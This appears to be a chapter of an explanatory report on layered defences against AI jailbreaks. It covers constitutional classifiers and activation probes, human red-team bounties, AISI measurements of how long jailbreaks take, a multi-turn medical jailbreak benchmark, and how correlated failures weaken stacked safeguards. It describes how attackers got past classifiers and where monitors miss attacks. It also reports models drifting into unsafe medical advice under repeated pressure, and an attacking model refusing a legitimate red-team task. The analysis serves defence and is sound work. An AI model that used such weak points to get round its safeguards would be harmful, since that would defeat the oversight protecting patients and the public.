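AI companies reason similarly about their own models. In *GPT-5.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI as writing that no single safeguard is sufficient against determined misuse. OpenAI's safeguards for that model include training, checks while the model writes, signals from users' accounts and different levels of access. OpenAI also says it used over 700,000 hours of chip time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, and that it fixes and retests the ones people report. Only tests of the finished system can show how much misuse still gets through.

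### Classifiers trained from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic builds classifiers from a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language about what to block and allow. The rules on chemical weapons, for example, forbid help with acquiring restricted chemicals but allow a list of common medicines.

A model without refusal training writes requests and answers that fit each rule. The researchers create more examples by translating and paraphrasing these and applying known jailbreak techniques, and they use a model to generate further attacks. They then train language models to distinguish forbidden examples from permitted ones, adding ordinary harmless text to limit over-refusal. The company can cover a new danger by rewriting the rules and generating new examples.

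The input classifier reads the user's message. After each token, the output classifier scores how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the product cuts the answer off once the score crosses a threshold. Qi and colleagues found that refusal training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. The output classifier makes up for this weakness by checking through to the last token.

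### The 2025 tests

Sharma and colleagues tested two versions, whose results are easy to confuse. Human attackers worked on an early prototype. Anthropic invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417).

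None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions in even half the detail an unguarded model would give, though nine contained answers to more than six. But the prototype refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which made it useless as a product.

The researchers also replayed a sample of the attackers' messages against different safeguards. The messages succeeded about 16% of the time against a model with no refusal training and about 14% against one with it. An input classifier cut the success rate to 2%, and adding an output classifier cut it to 0.5%. Refusal training produced the smallest proportional reduction in this test, which supports the idea that a system can be much safer than the model inside it.

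The later version was practical to run, but the human attackers never targeted it. Sharma and colleagues instead tested it on a prepared collection of jailbreaks aimed at ten questions about chemical weapons. The classifiers cut the share of jailbreaks that succeeded from 86% to less than 5%. They also raised the share of ordinary conversations refused by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%.

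Those figures cover chemical weapons alone. The same method wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic when applied to the prototype's broader rules. The attacks were also fixed in advance, and Nasr and colleagues' work shows that a good score against fixed attacks can be weak evidence of protection against people who adapt. The prototype's results are better evidence of that, but they come from a system too impractical to deploy.

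### A cheaper successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers designed to give strong protection with little computation. They read each answer together with the question, because an answer can look harmless on its own but be dangerous in context. Glukhov and colleagues' strictest proof therefore doesn't apply to them, since it covers only filters that check the answer alone.

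To save computing, the final system starts with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the activations of the model it protects:

score = w · a + b

Here a is the list of activations at a token, and w and b are numbers set in training. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing. If its score is high, a separate classifier examines the exchange and the system combines the two scores. The probe can afford many false alarms because each leads only to a second check, not to a refusal. The average cost of checking an exchange is

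cost = c₁ + e · c₂

where c₁ is the cost of the first check, c₂ the cost of the second, and e the share of exchanges that get both. With c₁ close to zero and e at 5.5%, the system costs about one eighteenth as much as running the second classifier on everything.

The table compares the four designs that human attackers tested. A jailbreak counted as "serious" if it got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gave.

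| Design | Attempts | Serious jailbreaks | Ordinary traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier that reads both | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The large reduction in computing is hard to dispute, but the gain in protection is less certain. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious jailbreak, which did not answer all eight questions. If the final system were no stronger than the first, the same number of attempts would still have produced one or no serious jailbreaks about 15% of the time. The designs also protected different Claude models.

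The paper's headline comparison is between the 0.05% refusal rate and the 0.38% from 2025. In its side-by-side test, though, the older design's refusal rate was only 0.073%, and two other designs refused less often than the final one. All the paper's authors work at Anthropic.

Attackers have beaten strong classifiers too. Cunningham and colleagues report that experts found universal jailbreaks for the third design, and in February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced an automated technique that produces such jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

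### How long an expert needs

AISI is a government body that tests leading models, often in cooperation with their developers. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, says testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they tried. Finding one for biological misuse took ten minutes on one leading system and more than seven hours on another released six months later.

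Finding and applying an already public attack took ten minutes, while inventing a new one took seven hours. If someone posted the new attack online, the next person might also need only minutes, until the company blocked it. Davies (2025), a member of the institute, calls time a "pretty rough metric" in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*.

The same model can be much harder to jailbreak on some subjects than on others. In Davies' example, a jailbreak took about five hours for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Jailbreaking recent models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to five hours. He attributes the improvement to companies' investment in particular safeguards. More capable models were only slightly harder to attack. In data from a public contest, models' scores on a science test explained about 10% of the variation in their resistance.

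Newer models still differ in how well they resist jailbreaks. In July 2026, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reported no universal jailbreak costing less than an estimated $14,000 for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in chemical, biological or cyber attacks, but Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were both jailbroken.

Medical advice is probably one of the poorly defended subjects, although neither AISI nor Davies gives a time for it. AISI notes that a subject with few harmless uses may be easier to defend. A company can block most detailed questions about growing a pathogen without troubling many people, but thousands of patients and nurses ask about doses. A classifier also protects only against the harms its developers wrote into its rules. Anthropic, for example, publishes a list of the harms that Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers are and are not meant to prevent. A clinic's chatbot could run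 on a model with excellent weapons classifiers and still have no protection against recommending thalidomide in pregnancy.

Whether seven hours is a useful barrier depends on the attacker. It would stop most patients who want a drug back tonight, but someone who has spent a year planning a biological attack would lose only one working day.

### Medical conversations over four turns

*MultiTurnPSB*, published in May 2026, tests a classifier on 466 medical conversations. Each starts with a risky patient question, such as whether bleach is safe on a wound. An attacking model, GPT-4o-mini, then reads the answers and writes three more messages to push for unsafe advice. GPT-4o-mini also judges each answer, and the table shows the share it judged unsafe.

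| Target model | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 34.8% | 77.7% | 77.5% | 78.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini with classifier | 17.2% | 46.1% | 29.0% | 26.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.8% | 28.3% | 10.5% | 4.1% |

The two unprotected models would have looked about equally safe in a test with single questions, but over four turns one got much worse and the other much better. Claude pointed out the manipulation in 0.9% of its first answers and 38.8% of its fourth answers.

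The 4.1% figure is partly due to a weak attacker. GPT-4o-mini wrote the attacks, and about half of its second messages only restated the request. When Claude Sonnet wrote them, Claude's unsafe rate at the second turn was 49.4%. The results from later turns in that test are unusable because the attacking Claude often refused to continue, and the software passed on its refusals as if they were patient messages.

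Many medical models seem to become less safe over several turns. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of Japanese medical ethics, found that the median safety score fell from about 9.5 to 5.5 over three turns. Specialised medical models did worst, ending below 4.0.

The classifier in *MultiTurnPSB* was GPT-4.1-mini itself, instructed to sort each message into one of five kinds of risk or mark it as harmless. When it detected a risk, the software put a warning in front of the message sent to the target model, but blocked nothing. On single messages, this classifier missed 5.4% of the harmful ones and flagged 45% of the harmless ones. Claude Sonnet, given the same task, missed 0.86% and flagged 16%, but the researchers did not use it to protect the target.

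At the fourth turn, the GPT classifier identified the right kind of risk less than half the time, but it labelled only 1.5% of the messages harmless. With its warnings in place, 26.6% of answers were still unsafe. Most of those answers must have come after a warning, unless the classifier did far worse in the protected conversations. A product that blocked every flagged message would have prevented them, but it would also have blocked harmless messages flagged by mistake.

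The false-alarm rates probably overstate the problem for ordinary patients, because they come from 100 harmless prompts that test designers wrote to resemble dangerous ones. A much lower rate could still overwhelm a clinic. If 10 of 1,000 messages are harmful and a classifier catches all 10 but flags 5% of the rest, a nurse who reviews the flagged messages will read about 60, of which about 50 are harmless. After weeks of this, she may start to approve them without reading closely.

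### Taking decisions away from the model

A dispensing system can avoid some of this trade-off by giving the model fewer decisions to make. Goh and colleagues recommend "least privilege", a principle from computer security that gives each part of a system only the permissions its task requires. In their example, a hospital's discharge assistant may draft changes to a patient's medicines, but a clinician has to approve them before the official list changes. Before each call the model makes to another program, a separate check confirms that the model has permission for that action. Goh and colleagues base this recommendation on general security practice and report no measurements of how well it works in a hospital.

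For the renewal assistant described at the start, the division might look like this.

| Subject | What ordinary software can settle | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | Whether it is on the permitted list and the patient has a prescription | Whether it still suits her |
| Dose | Copying it from the prescription | Whether her kidneys or a new drug call for a change |
| Timing | Whether enough days have passed since the last supply | Whether she has a good reason to ask early |
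| Health questions | Whether she answered them all, and whether she ticked "yes" | What a vague answer or an unlisted symptom means |
| Blood test | Whether it is recent and within set limits | Whether a borderline result matters for her |

A company can estimate the value of limits enforced by software outside the model by assuming that an attacker controls every word the model writes. If the software copies the dose from the prescription, the attacker can't raise it. If it checks how many days have passed since the last supply before allowing a renewal, he can't get ten renewals in an afternoon. These rules work however persuasive the attacker is and whichever jailbreak he uses.

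Under the same assumption, he can still renew a permitted drug that no longer suits the patient, because the software has no rule for that. He can also write a misleading summary for the physician. The software could reduce that risk by showing the physician the patient's own answers and the pharmacy record next to the summary. This would not help if the patient lied, as did the woman whose physician had stopped her drug.

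The company could turn more judgements into rules, though this would make the service somewhat worse for honest patients. It could replace the conversation with tick boxes, which would leave the model nothing to misinterpret, but a patient might then have nowhere to mention an unusual symptom. It could refuse every early request, including those from people who had lost their tablets. Or it could send all the cases in the right-hand column to a physician, as Utah does for now with every renewal, but it would then lose much of the time it hoped to save.

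Fixed rules can also fail through ordinary programming errors. During the test of Anthropic's prototype, one report at first looked like a universal jailbreak. The classifier had correctly flagged the harmful answers, but the software sent up to 128 more tokens after the flag. An engineer can fix such an error permanently, but only after someone finds it by attacking the finished product.

### The arithmetic of layers

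Sharma and colleagues compare their safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that the next slice may cover. How much gets through depends on whether the holes line up. For three layers, the share of attacks that all of them miss is

P(all miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first did) × P(third misses, given that both did)

Suppose three layers of safeguards miss 10%, 5% and 20% of attacks (these numbers are invented). If the layers fail independently, 0.1% of attacks get through all three (0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.001). But if an attack that beats the first layer has a 50% chance of beating each of the others, 2.5% get through (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025), which is 25 times as many.

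| Of 10,000 attacks | Past the first layer | Past the second | Past the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 1,000 | 50 | 10 |
| Correlated failures | 1,000 | 500 | 250 |

Testing each layer separately would not reveal the difference. In the correlated case, the second layer still lets through 500 of the 10,000 attacks, or 5%, but they are the same 500 that the first layer missed. A company can conclude from the three miss rates only that between 0% and 5% of attacks will get through all three layers.

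The difference matters even more when attackers can retry. If tries are independent, an attacker needs 693 of them for an even chance of success when each has a 0.1% chance of working, but only 28 when each has a 2.5% chance. If the service closes an account after five tries, the attacker's chance of getting through first is 0.5% at the lower rate and 12% at the higher rate.

Similar layers of protection tend to fail on the same attacks. Cunningham and colleagues compared how their classifiers scored about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks. The rankings from the two language-model classifiers were more alike than those from the probe and the larger language-model classifier. Combining the probe with the larger classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two language-model classifiers. All three were trained on much the same examples, so reading the protected model's activations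 seems to have added something that reading the text did not.

Some subjects are hard for every layer of safeguards. In *MultiTurnPSB*, unsafe answers rose most on health misinformation, from 15.0% to 83.8% over four turns. The GPT classifier also missed a larger share of messages on this subject than on any other, 27.5%. Multiplying the layers' average miss rates would therefore make a system look safer on health misinformation than it is.

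Layers can also fail together when a later one depends on an earlier one. A physician who reads only the model's summary is unlikely to catch what the model left out. A patient's lie can get past the model, the classifier and the physician because all three rely on the same story. Checking that story against an outside record would add more protection than a fourth reviewer.
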